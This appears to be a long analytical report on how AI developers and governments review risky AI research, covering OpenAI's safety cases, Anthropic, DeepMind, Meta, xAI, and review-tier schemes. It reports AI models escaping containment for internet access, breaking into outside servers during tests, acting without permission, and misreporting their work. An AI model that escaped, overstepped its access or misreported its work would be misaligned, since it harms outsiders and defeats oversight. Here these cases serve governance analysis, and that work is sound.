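### Stricter rules for more capable models

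The same announcement described rules that get stricter as models become more capable. OpenAI now requires monitoring for reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. For Astra, the company requires monitoring for all use with tools, including everyday research and internal work. OpenAI also applies its strictest security to any work with Astra or with models built for cybersecurity, and to all other cyber-related work.

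Before this, the company concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the most dangerous work. It did not monitor every training run or test in which a model had tools, so evaluations could go unmonitored, as they did in July.

The rules also shifted the burden of proof to those who want to continue after a security alert. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, before this rule, on-call staff had advised after a security alert that an ExploitGym run could continue.

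A team can easily tell whether a model has tools, but it is harder to tell whether a model still in training is as capable as Sol, and the answer can change during the run. A cautious team would assume that any large new model will reach Sol's level.

OpenAI has also added a check before wider internal use. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) describes a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" for Astra, which required OpenAI to test whether the model behaved as intended before more employees could use it. Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, doesn't explain what result would have blocked wider use or who would have decided. He writes that OpenAI will slow or stop the development of systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard.

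Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so the roles of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may change.

### The September guidelines

The August rules did not prevent another escape. On September 20 a research model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI says it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

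On September 28, during this second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting.

According to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior leaders should review the safety case for a run, including the head of the research team or a vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. Each of them should be able to veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run should be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and both should count in their performance reviews. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority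 safety alert within a set time. If a model turns out to be misaligned, the team should be able to trace where else the company used it, for example to generate training data or grade other models, so that it can undo the effects.

The guidelines also cover steps before and after the decision. The blogger thezvi lists these steps in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. They include written objections from people who try to imagine how the run could fail, audits, investigations of the causes of incidents, and public disclosure afterwards.

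Individual vetoes are a big improvement on a committee that only makes recommendations, because one unconvinced person can stop a run. But in practice much will depend on the head of safety, because a research lead who has spent months preparing a run is unlikely to veto it, and a chief scientist usually wants the results too. The Preparedness Framework lets the company's leadership reject its safety group's advice, and it is unclear whether the chief executive could also overrule a veto, which would make the veto merely advisory.

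Making leaders answerable for incidents gives the person who wants the run a personal reason to make it safe, but also a reason to describe any incident as minor, so somebody else should judge how serious it was. thezvi would count any attempt by a model to break the rules as an incident, even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up. This seems right to me because the company can learn nearly as much about the model from a blocked attempt as from a successful one, without harm to outsiders.

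OpenAI has started to apply the guidelines and expects to revise them. Agentic research jobs, in which a model uses tools to carry out research tasks, now reportedly also need an approved safety justification.

OpenAI also decided that week not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported that the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so the decision stopped a product rather than a line of research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business. Customers wouldn't have liked a model that misled them about its work, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial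 reasons not to release it. A model that customers badly wanted but the head of safety didn't trust would better test the procedure.

### What goes into a safety case

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases, which, unlike checklists, require the developer to make an argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for a developer to explain why its system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counts training and fine-tuning as development. A safety case normally states the activity it covers, the claim, the reasons for believing the claim, and the evidence for each reason.

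Imagine that a team wants to spend two weeks training a model to repair faults in software. The model will have a command line but no internet connection. A much shortened safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** During this run, the model will not reach any computer outside the training cluster. Nobody will use the model for other work until a separate review approves it.
- **Containment:** The cluster has no connection to the internet. As evidence, the team attaches the results of a three-day test in which the company's strongest existing model tried to get out of the same cluster and failed.
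- **Tasks:** The model can complete the tasks honestly. Staff checked a random sample of 500, found six that were impossible, and traced the fault to one source, which they removed.
- **Behavior:** The previous version rarely tried to get around restrictions. The team attaches test results and a search of the earlier training records, and notes the cases in which the model seemed to know that it was in a test.
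- **Stopping the run:** A monitor covers every session, and someone is always on duty who can stop the run. In a drill last week, this took four minutes from the first alert.
- **Remaining doubts:** The new model may become better at escaping than the model that tested the cluster. The team will repeat the test after one week with the partly trained model, and will stop if it gets out.
- **Objections:** One engineer thinks that a software library shared with another cluster offers a way out. The team has removed the library from this run.

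A reviewer can challenge a document like this at specific points. For example, they can ask whether the escape test used the same network settings as the real run, whether a sample of 500 tasks would catch a rare fault, and whether the person on duty at 3 a.m. actually has the authority to stop an expensive run. If the team can't answer one of these questions, the reviewer knows which part of the argument has failed and what evidence would fix it.

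Nobody could have supported the claim about tasks in a safety case for the July tests, because many of the agents had impossible tasks. Anthropic's tests would have failed on containment if the reviewers had insisted on a test result.

### Does the name fit?

OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star." It acknowledges that its own documents will be hard to make as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity.

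In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They work on AI safety and law at the University of York, and argue that the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI need rethinking, with more attention to what older safety-critical industries have learned.

People from industries such as nuclear power may understandably be uneasy about calling a developer's argument for training a model a "safety case", because the term could make educated guesses seem as authoritative as a nuclear inspection. Engineers who write a safety case for a reactor know what its parts do and have records of how similar parts failed. A developer about to train a model has no such knowledge or records, and the system to be assessed won't exist until training has changed the model. The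 developer's safety case therefore has to be about the training process, and its evidence about behavior has to come from an earlier model.

thezvi has a different worry, which is that the guidelines work by listing the ways a run could go wrong. A list can't cover a failure that nobody has thought of, and a more capable model is more likely to find one. He thinks that even carrying out every guideline would not amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, though he still considers the list far better than current practice.

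I find these criticisms persuasive as a warning about the word "safe", but much less persuasive as a reason not to write the documents. Even a weak argument, once written, gives colleagues something to contradict. If OpenAI had written such a document before July, somebody would have had to state that the agents were isolated from one another, and the team that had already seen otherwise could have objected.

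### From research to release

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divided a model's life into three stages: research, when the company trains and tests it in isolated environments; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, when other people and organizations get access. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. Reviewers consider whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it will have access to.

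The reviews are necessary because the protections change from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI can't yet trust the model, so it relies on isolation and monitoring and trains frontier models without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees may give the model access to the internet and to the company's messages and code. Isolation then provides much less protection, so the company has to rely more on the model's good behavior and on limits built into the surrounding system. The review before internal deployment is therefore arguably the most important in the three-stage process, although the one before release gets more attention from customers and journalists.

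OpenAI is vague about who carries out these reviews. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the SSC. The safety review is compulsory, but the word "may" means that SAG, the company's best-known safety group, might not take part. A review by the team that trained the model would be very different from a review by SAG, and an outsider can't tell which a particular model received.

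A review between stages also can't prevent harm within the first stage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were still in research and would not yet have reached the review for internal deployment. The September guidelines help because they apply before and during a reinforcement learning run. They are less clearly suited to evaluations, where nobody is training the model, but the August monitoring rules do cover those. Monitoring can catch a bad test in progress, but somebody should also have to justify the test before it begins.

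OpenAI has made it easier to stop research work by building a "Control Room" that can cut off a workload's further model output within 35 seconds of receiving an order. The control is part of the company's central systems, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch. The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI and measures only the last and easiest step, which is carrying out a decision to stop. In June and July, the delay came from people who had seen the warning signs but did not understand them.

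### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a written policy on dangerous capabilities since 2023, longer than any other frontier company. Its Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pausing training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's capacity to control them.

Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decisions, and had to share them with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of companies' 2025 policies on the web forum LessWrong, shows that Anthropic also planned to write something close to a safety case. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would identify the most immediate risks from a model that pursued the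 wrong goals, and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026. Version 3 relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's plans for improving safety, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger that its models pose with their safeguards in place. A Risk Report can give directors, trustees and the public a much better overall picture than a set of test scores. But it covers the company's models in general, so it can at most inform the separate decision about whether a particular training run should start.

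Version 3 also dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted the irony that OpenAI slowed work on one of its own models six months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to do so.

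The argument has some merit, because a pause by one company doesn't protect anyone from its rivals' models, and the company might lose its influence over the industry. But it applies much better to competition over capabilities than to accidents. If Anthropic is about to run a test that could damage a stranger's server, stopping the test prevents that damage whatever OpenAI is doing. A condition about competitors makes little sense for this kind of harm, and it would rarely allow a pause when several companies have similar capabilities.

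After discovering that Claude models had broken into three organizations during tests, Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, the company said in a post on August 31. It also reportedly delayed pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by six weeks. Yet on August 19, Axios had reported the company's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

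These measures show that a company can stop work without having promised to. They also went further than a reader of the August 19 statement would have expected. The old commitment gave outsiders a condition they could hold Anthropic to. Without that commitment, the company decides each time whether to pause, for how long, and whether to tell anyone.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm. It also uses earlier warning signs, called alert thresholds, to give the company time to react. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff write a response plan. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the 2025 rule, which requires approval from "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or the Trust & Compliance Council.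 Requiring approval is better than only seeking advice, but the rule doesn't specify which council would decide in a given case.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind said it would carry out safety case reviews before releasing models that had reached the relevant critical levels. It extended the reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Under this policy, some internal use was subject to safety case review a year before OpenAI's guidelines. But a model that was good at hacking and unexceptional at AI research would not have needed such a review before employees used it.

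Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of the catastrophic attacks the framework describes, Meta limits access to a core research team and doesn't release the model. If the model would uniquely enable such an attack and Meta can't reduce the risk, the company promises to stop development, a commitment few companies have made so plainly. A leadership team decides whether to release a model after reviewing a risk assessment. But the framework focuses on what malicious people could do with a model, so it largely doesn't cover tests run by well-meaning employees in which the model attacks a stranger on its own.

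xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, published a Risk Management Framework in August 2025. It covers both misuse and loss of control, and ties deployment to numerical results. For example, xAI would accept a model for deployment if it lied less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A numerical limit is easy to check, which is a real advantage over phrases such as "acceptable levels", but this limit is so generous that it would stop very little. The framework assigns particular risks to "risk owners" at the company. Because its limits apply to deployment, they do little to govern what a model may do while it is still in training.

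### The procedures compared

Every entry in this table is based on the companies' own descriptions of their rules. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe policies from 2025, which the companies may have changed since.

| Company | What starts a review | Main document | Who decides | What the company says it can or did stop | Research mostly outside the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
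| OpenAI | A frontier reinforcement learning run, or a move to internal or external deployment | A safety case for the run; a written justification for accepting the risk from a model | Senior leaders with individual vetoes over a run; company leadership, advised by SAG, on safeguards | It has paused training, tests and internal access, and cancelled a release | Smaller models; much work without tools |
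| Anthropic | New dangerous capabilities, and regular assessment of its models | Risk Reports | Under the 2025 rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | It has paused risky training environments and outside tests, but no longer commits to pausing | Individual experiments that don't change the overall risk |
| Google DeepMind | An alert threshold or critical capability level | A response plan or safety case | One or more company councils | Releases, and some large internal deployments | Models below the thresholds; internal use of most other models |
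| Meta | Signs that a model could help with a catastrophic attack | A risk assessment | A leadership team | Release, and in the worst case development | Accidents that a model causes by itself |
| xAI | A plan to deploy a model | Results of set tests | Company leaders and "risk owners" | Deployment | Training and testing |

The last column matters because all five companies start from the power of a general-purpose model. The drug-discovery software that proposed nerve agents in 2022 was small and specialized. It would have been far less capable than Sol at almost everything, and nobody would have connected it to the internet or used reinforcement learning to train it to hack, so a procedure built around frontier models could easily miss it. Such a procedure could also miss a dangerous paper that describes a method but contains no model. The companies may catch such work through other reviews,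 as DeepMind's research committee was supposed to, but their frontier safety policies aren't designed for it.

Outside evidence supports some facts about these procedures. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research examined the July attack at OpenAI's offices, and customers can see that GPT-6.1 Astra was never released. But only the companies can currently say whether three leaders read a safety case before a run, or whether anyone has ever used a veto.

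Some former OpenAI employees doubt that the company's practice matches its documents. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany its models, described a "broken" culture in an article for The Atlantic. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes his view that the company, moving "from one launch to the next", was not taking the care that the work needed. He wanted OpenAI to plan slowly and build in layers of redundancy, as nuclear plants and busy airports do, so that one person's mistake wouldn't lead to disaster. His doubts deserve more weight than an ordinary critic's because he worked on the documents that outsiders rely on to judge the company. Still, he is one former employee with a strong opinion, and OpenAI may have improved since he left. OpenAI agreed in November to let four outside organizations assess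 parts of its work, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety procedures.

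## How can the depth of review be matched to the hazard of a project?

To review projects in proportion to their hazard, a laboratory has to sort them before studying most of them closely. American biologists use the six NIH levels for this. Jordan, whose 2019 design for an AI review committee borrowed from biosafety, tried to build equivalent levels for AI research.

### Jordan's risk groups

Jordan starts with four groups, which she bases on how badly a system could interfere with people's ability to make decisions, or with the welfare of people and animals:

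- *Group 1* poses no such threat. Her example is game software that predicts how a player will perform and adjusts the game.
- *Group 2* could interfere to a limited extent if nobody takes precautions in time. Examples are an autocorrect program that makes people worse at writing, and diagnostic software that makes doctors worse at diagnosing without it.
- *Group 3* could interfere significantly, including with a person's sense of self. Jordan's example is a robot that forms emotional bonds, as in the film *AI*. Developers should work on countermeasures at the same time as the system.
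- *Group 4* could do irreparable damage, and countermeasures are a distant prospect. An example is a superintelligent system that copies itself beyond human control.

A parallel set of groups for autonomous systems runs from robot vacuum cleaners to humanoid robots, according to how dependent their users might become. Like NIH, Jordan then uses a second scale for who has to agree:

| Level of review | AI risk groups | Example |
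|---|---|---|
| Exempt | None given | Demonstrating a system without a network connection to a class; buying a commercial AI system to study it |
| Notify the local committee before starting | 1 | Reverse engineering an existing system when the outcome is uncertain |
| Local committee approves before the start | 2 | Testing an algorithm that responds to signs of stress, with no people or animals involved |
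| Local committee and the IRB or animal committee approve, with federal advice | 2 and 3 | Trying out a self-correcting algorithm on healthy, monitored volunteers |
| Local committee reviews, with federal advice on containment or remedies | 3 | Deploying a self-replicating system on a loosely controlled network; testing "kill switches" in a mature system |
| Local committee and federal committee both review | 3 and 4 | Deploying a system that has no reliable off switch |

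The local committee would have at least seven members, including AI specialists and one person from outside the institution. Researchers would describe network access, security measures and possible dual uses on the application form. They would also explain how they planned to publish their results, so the committee could discuss publication before there were any results.

The second scale holds up better than the first. Jordan recognized in 2019 that a network connection can matter as much as the system itself, and Group 3 appears at three levels because the researcher's plans matter too.

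The groups don't fit the incidents of 2026 well. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server doesn't make anyone worse at making decisions, so on a narrow reading it belongs in Group 1, a lower group than autocorrect. A reviewer could place it in a higher group by arguing that a break-in harms people's welfare. The exemption for commercial systems is also outdated. In 2019 it covered someone who bought a chatbot to see how it worked, but today it could cover a team that buys access to a frontier model, gives it a command line and studies how well it hacks.

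The top levels of Jordan's scheme required a federal committee, which did not exist and would have needed authorization from Congress. She modelled it on NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, but NIH had turned that body into a forum for broader discussion in April 2019, a few months before she published. A university that adopted her scheme on its own could have used the lower levels immediately. For a Group 4 project, it would have had to find its own outside reviewers or let the local committee decide alone.

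### China's review procedures

China introduced an official graded system in 2023 with the Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*. The measures cover research on people and animals, and also research that involves neither but could endanger health, the environment or public order. The Common Rule has no equivalent of this last category, which could include a training run with no human subjects.

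There are four procedures:

1. The *general* procedure is the default. At least five members of the institution's ethics committee meet, and two-thirds of those present must agree. They normally have 30 days.
2. The *simplified* procedure needs only two members. It is for projects of no more than minimal risk, minor changes to approved projects, and follow-up checks where little has changed. The reviewers must give their reasons for using it.
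3. *Expert reconsideration* is for activities on a government list. The committee reviews the project first, and then a government department convenes at least five outside experts to check the committee's opinion. Members of the original committee can't sit on the panel.
4. The *emergency* procedure is for urgent cases. The committee normally finishes its review within 72 hours.

A project moves from the simplified procedure to a full meeting if the reviewers reach a negative opinion, have doubts or disagree, or if any one of them asks for a meeting. The first classification can therefore be quick, because a single uneasy reviewer can still send the project to full review.

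China adopted rules specifically for AI on March 20, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) provides an unofficial translation. The rules keep the same four procedures. An institution without a suitable committee can use an outside service center. Committees must normally check listed projects every six months, compared with every 12 months for other projects. The lead researcher must report changes in risk, and a significant change in a listed project requires a new review and another expert review.

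*China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the list of systems needing expert review includes those that merge people with machines and strongly affect people's behavior, mental state or health. Geopolitechs adds highly automated decision-making and systems that can influence public opinion. These categories depend mostly on what a system is for. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was asked to look up a statistic, so it probably wouldn't have reached the experts. An ordinary committee might still have caught the problem, because under the rules it has to consider whether a system stays controllable in "open environments" and whether there is a plan for emergencies.

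The entry on public opinion is there partly for political reasons. An earlier draft of the rules, translated by Georgetown University's research center CSET as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, requires committees to confirm that a technology doesn't undermine the Communist Party-led social order. A laboratory elsewhere could copy the procedures without this requirement, but it should notice how easily a government or company can add its own interests to a list of hazards, as Google did with its "sensitive topics".

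### Canada's four levels

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments that use software to make or recommend decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit or a visa. A department answers a questionnaire, and the score puts the system at one of four levels. The effects are usually brief and reversible at Level I, likely to be reversible and short-term at Level II, ongoing and hard to reverse at Level III, and permanent at Level IV.

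The requirements rise with the level. As first issued, the directive required outside expert review for systems at Level II and above. At Levels III and IV, a person had to make the final decision, and a Level IV system also needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers.

Reversibility is a good basis for levels, because a department can often tell whether it could undo a mistake even when it can't tell how likely the mistake is. But the questionnaire also reduces a department's impact score by 15% if the department earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions. Level III starts just above 50%, so a system that scores 55% can drop to Level II, where a person doesn't have to make the final decision. The department fills in the form itself, so a well-written account of its precautions can lead to lighter review.

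The directive also exempts systems in test environments. This makes sense for benefits software, which can't refuse anyone a benefit until officials use it, but it would be wrong for an AI laboratory, where several of the worst incidents happened during tests.

### Which facts should trigger closer review?

A trigger for deeper review should be a question that has some connection to the harm, that researchers can answer before they start, and whose answer someone else can check.

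*Training compute*, the amount of calculation used to train a model, does well on the first two counts. A developer has to book the chips in advance, and the spending is hard to hide. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier models uses 10^26. Compute is less closely tied to harm, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less of it, and the drug-discovery software that proposed nerve agents in 2022 used very little by these standards. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, partly addressed this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

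*Capability* is more closely connected to harm, which is why the frontier companies use it for their thresholds, but someone has to measure it. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers some way behind the leaders, starts with inexpensive public tests of general ability and of skills relevant to weapons, hacking and AI research. If the model scores well below the frontier models of early 2024, and the developer hasn't specially trained it on chemical or biological data, no further work is necessary. Otherwise, much more thorough testing begins. The condition about training data would catch a small chemistry model that a general test would miss.

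*Access to tools and networks* would have been the most useful trigger in 2026. Researchers can say in a minute whether a model has such access, and the staff who run the computers can check the answer. But a sincere answer can be wrong, as Anthropic's was, so reviewers should ask for the result of an escape test. Access to tools alone is too common to justify a committee meeting, since even a small model with a calculator has it.

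*Deliberately creating a hazard* is easy to recognize, since researchers usually know when they are training a model to lie or removing its safeguards. But a review triggered only by this would have missed the Medicare agent, whose developers weren't trying to create anything dangerous. The trigger also burdens safety researchers most. Jordan would send tests of off switches in mature systems to the second-highest level of review, while a project that never tested its off switch might attract less attention. Deliberately creating a hazard should bring a project to someone's notice, and what happens next should depend on the strength of the model.

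To judge *reversibility*, a reviewer might imagine that the experiment has gone wrong and ask what the team couldn't undo within a few days. The team could restore a damaged server from a backup, but it couldn't recall private data that someone had copied or a model that other people had downloaded.

Publication is nearly always irreversible, and researchers can predict what they will publish better than what a model will do. They should answer a question about publication at the start of a project, as on Jordan's form, and again when they have results. Most papers need no further review. Reviewers should look more closely if the work would both help someone do serious harm and give them information they couldn't easily find elsewhere.

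Reviewers should consider a model's capability and access together. A strong model without tools can produce harmful text, and a weak model with tools can cause damage, but most of the damage in 2026 came from strong models with access to other people's computers. Under a simple rule, the committee would review a project if its model is near the frontier and can act outside its test environment, or could do so if one barrier failed. An experienced reviewer would take a quick look at projects with any other single trigger.

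### Could one number measure capability?

OpenAI proposed on November 30, 2026 that the whole industry share a set of capability thresholds, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI's earlier essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that developers might one day need independent review before training and might agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power.

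The proposed measure is *perplexity*, used alongside other tests. Language models process and produce text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers take text that wasn't in the model's training data, record the probability the model gave to each actual next token, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. This average is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same as guessing between two equally likely tokens.

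In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, relates what models can do to their scores on the company's main dataset, where lower is better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not to cross it until they can monitor models better, for instance with a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning.

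Benchmarks stop being useful for comparing models when every model gets nearly full marks, while perplexity has kept falling for years. A developer can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, which would give reviewers an early warning that a new model may have abilities nobody has tested for.

Most of the objections to perplexity concern what it leaves out. Pachocki acknowledges that it doesn't reflect reasoning, which makes models far more capable without reducing their perplexity. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from one larger model, came from later stages of training. A reviewer who relied on perplexity would have had little reason to treat GPT-5.2 as more hazardous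 than GPT-4, even though GPT-5.2 was much better at the long tasks in which agents go wrong.

A second problem is that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare. Taylor and McCoy explain in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that models which divide text into tokens differently get systematically different scores. For example, two models might give the same probability to a sentence, with a total negative logarithm of 12. If one splits the sentence into 10 tokens, it scores 1.2. If the other splits it into 15, it scores 0.8. With a limit of 1.0, only the second would have crossed it. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests in a quote published by thezvi that the total be divided by the length of the text in bytes instead, which would fix this. Microsoft has scored one of its models at 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset. That comparison is fair because both companies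 use the same tokenizer, but most developers don't have access to the dataset.

A model's score for predicting text also depends on which text is used. OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, so they may be a good guide to a model's programming ability but a much poorer guide to its knowledge of biology. Outsiders can't verify the scores, according to a TechCrunch report cited by the Greek technology site Infocom. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity, meaning the one that predicts text better on average, isn't always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on how confident each model is.

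For now, OpenAI's proposal only suggests where a trigger might go. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays Reuters' report that the proposal doesn't specify what the safety milestone would be, how anyone would measure it, or who would check.

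Perplexity is more useful inside one laboratory, where the dataset and tokenizer can stay the same. If perplexity falls sharply with a new model, the laboratory could automatically reopen the classification of every project about to use that model. But high perplexity shouldn't excuse a project from review, because perplexity doesn't depend on the model's tools or what it learned later.

### Why not multiply probability by severity?

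The textbook way to rank risks is by *expected harm*, the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity. If an experiment has a one in ten chance of causing $10,000 of damage, the expected harm is $1,000. This method works well for ordinary losses, because a laboratory that runs hundreds of such experiments can predict its yearly costs fairly accurately, set money aside for them, and learn from each accident.

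An experiment with a one in a million chance of causing $1 billion of damage also has an expected harm of $1,000, but nobody can know that the chance is one in a million. If the real figure could be anywhere between one in 100 million and one in 10,000, the expected harm is between $10 and $100,000. The lower figure would justify an exemption and the higher one a committee meeting, so the level of review depends almost entirely on a guess, usually the researcher's.

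A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than people expect. If a laboratory has done 1,000 similar runs without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per run, at the usual 95% confidence level. If an accident would cause $1 billion in harm, the expected harm could be as high as about $3 million per run. The calculation also assumes that the next run resembles the previous ones, which is doubtful if the model is more capable.

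Successful projects also can't make up for a catastrophe. A company can pay for a damaged server out of the profits from its other projects, but the people who die in an epidemic don't benefit from the experiments that went well.

Organizations define even severity differently. METR suggests that a catastrophic risk might mean thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or *hundreds* of billions of dollars of damage. A disaster that caused $20 billion of damage but hurt nobody would meet only the first definition.

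Reviewers should not ignore probability, because someone can imagine a route from almost any project to the end of the world. A practical method is to choose the review tier based on the worst plausible outcome, then consider probability during the review, when there is evidence to discuss. "Plausible" should mean that someone can describe each step leading to the outcome. For example, a model that is good at hacking could get out through a shared software service, find a hospital's network and shut it down. Each of those steps resembles something agents have done or could do. A small model that classifies photographs of birds has no comparable first step.

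### How wide should the net be?

Any method of sorting projects will miss some hazardous ones and flag some harmless ones. In an invented example, a laboratory runs 1,000 projects a year, of which 10 are hazardous, and can use either of two screens to choose which projects get a full review. Screen A catches 90% of the hazardous projects and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Screen B catches 99% but wrongly flags 20%.

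| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous projects caught | 9 | 9.9 |
| Harmless projects flagged | 49.5 | 198 |
| Full reviews | 58.5 | 207.9 |
| Hazardous projects missed | 1 | 0.1 |
| Reviewers' time, at 20 hours a review | 1,170 hours | 4,158 hours |

Screen B requires 149.4 more reviews than Screen A to catch 0.9 more hazardous projects (the fractions are averages over many years). That is 166 extra reviews, or 3,320 hours, for each additional hazardous project caught. Screen A needs less than one full-time reviewer, while Screen B needs between two and three.

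Whether B is worth its cost depends on how much harm the missed projects would do. If an hour of review costs $100, each additional hazardous project that B catches costs $332,000. Suppose that a hazardous project that escapes review has a one in ten chance of causing harm, and that review would prevent the harm half the time. Each additional catch then prevents one-twentieth of the harm on average, so B pays for itself only if the typical harm would exceed about $6.6 million. A break-in that costs its victim $50,000 is far below that threshold. A theft of millions of medical records might exceed it, and an accident with a dangerous pathogen easily could. It would therefore make sense to use B for projects whose worst plausible outcome is catastrophic, and A for the rest.

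The choice between A and B also affects the reviewers. With A, about one in six or seven flagged projects is hazardous. With B, it is one in 21, and a reviewer who has just approved 20 harmless projects in a row may not read the next one very carefully.

A brief second screening of the projects B flags keeps most of B's benefit and takes only slightly more time than A. If an experienced reviewer spends an hour on each of the 207.9 flagged projects, clearing 80% of the harmless ones and wrongly clearing 5% of the hazardous ones, 49 projects go on to full review, including 9.4 of the 10 hazardous ones. The total is about 1,190 hours. METR's template similarly puts inexpensive tests before thorough ones.

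A real laboratory wouldn't know these percentages, and it would have trouble estimating them by auditing a random sample of the projects its screen let through. With Screen A, only one of the roughly 940 unflagged projects is hazardous, so an audit of 50 has about a 5% chance of including it. A clean audit would therefore be weak evidence that the screen works. The laboratory would learn more by slipping a few invented hazardous projects in among the real ones and counting how many the screen caught.

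### Five projects

The five projects below range from one that needs no review to one that people outside the laboratory should examine. In "delegated" review, one or two experienced reviewers handle the project without a meeting.

| Project | Tier | Main reason | What would raise the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research on a small open model | Exempt | Anyone can already download the model, and it has no tools | A method that also strips the safeguards from much stronger models |
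| A study of how well a model persuades volunteers | Delegated review, plus the IRB | The results could help people who want to mislead the public | Releasing the persuasive model, or testing it on voters who haven't agreed to take part |
| Training a small model to deceive | Notice only | The hazard is deliberate, but the model is weak and isolated | A frontier model, tools, or plans to share the result |
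| A dangerous-capability test with tools | Full committee | A strong model without its usual safeguards is trying to do harm | A new kind of target, or any connection to outside systems |
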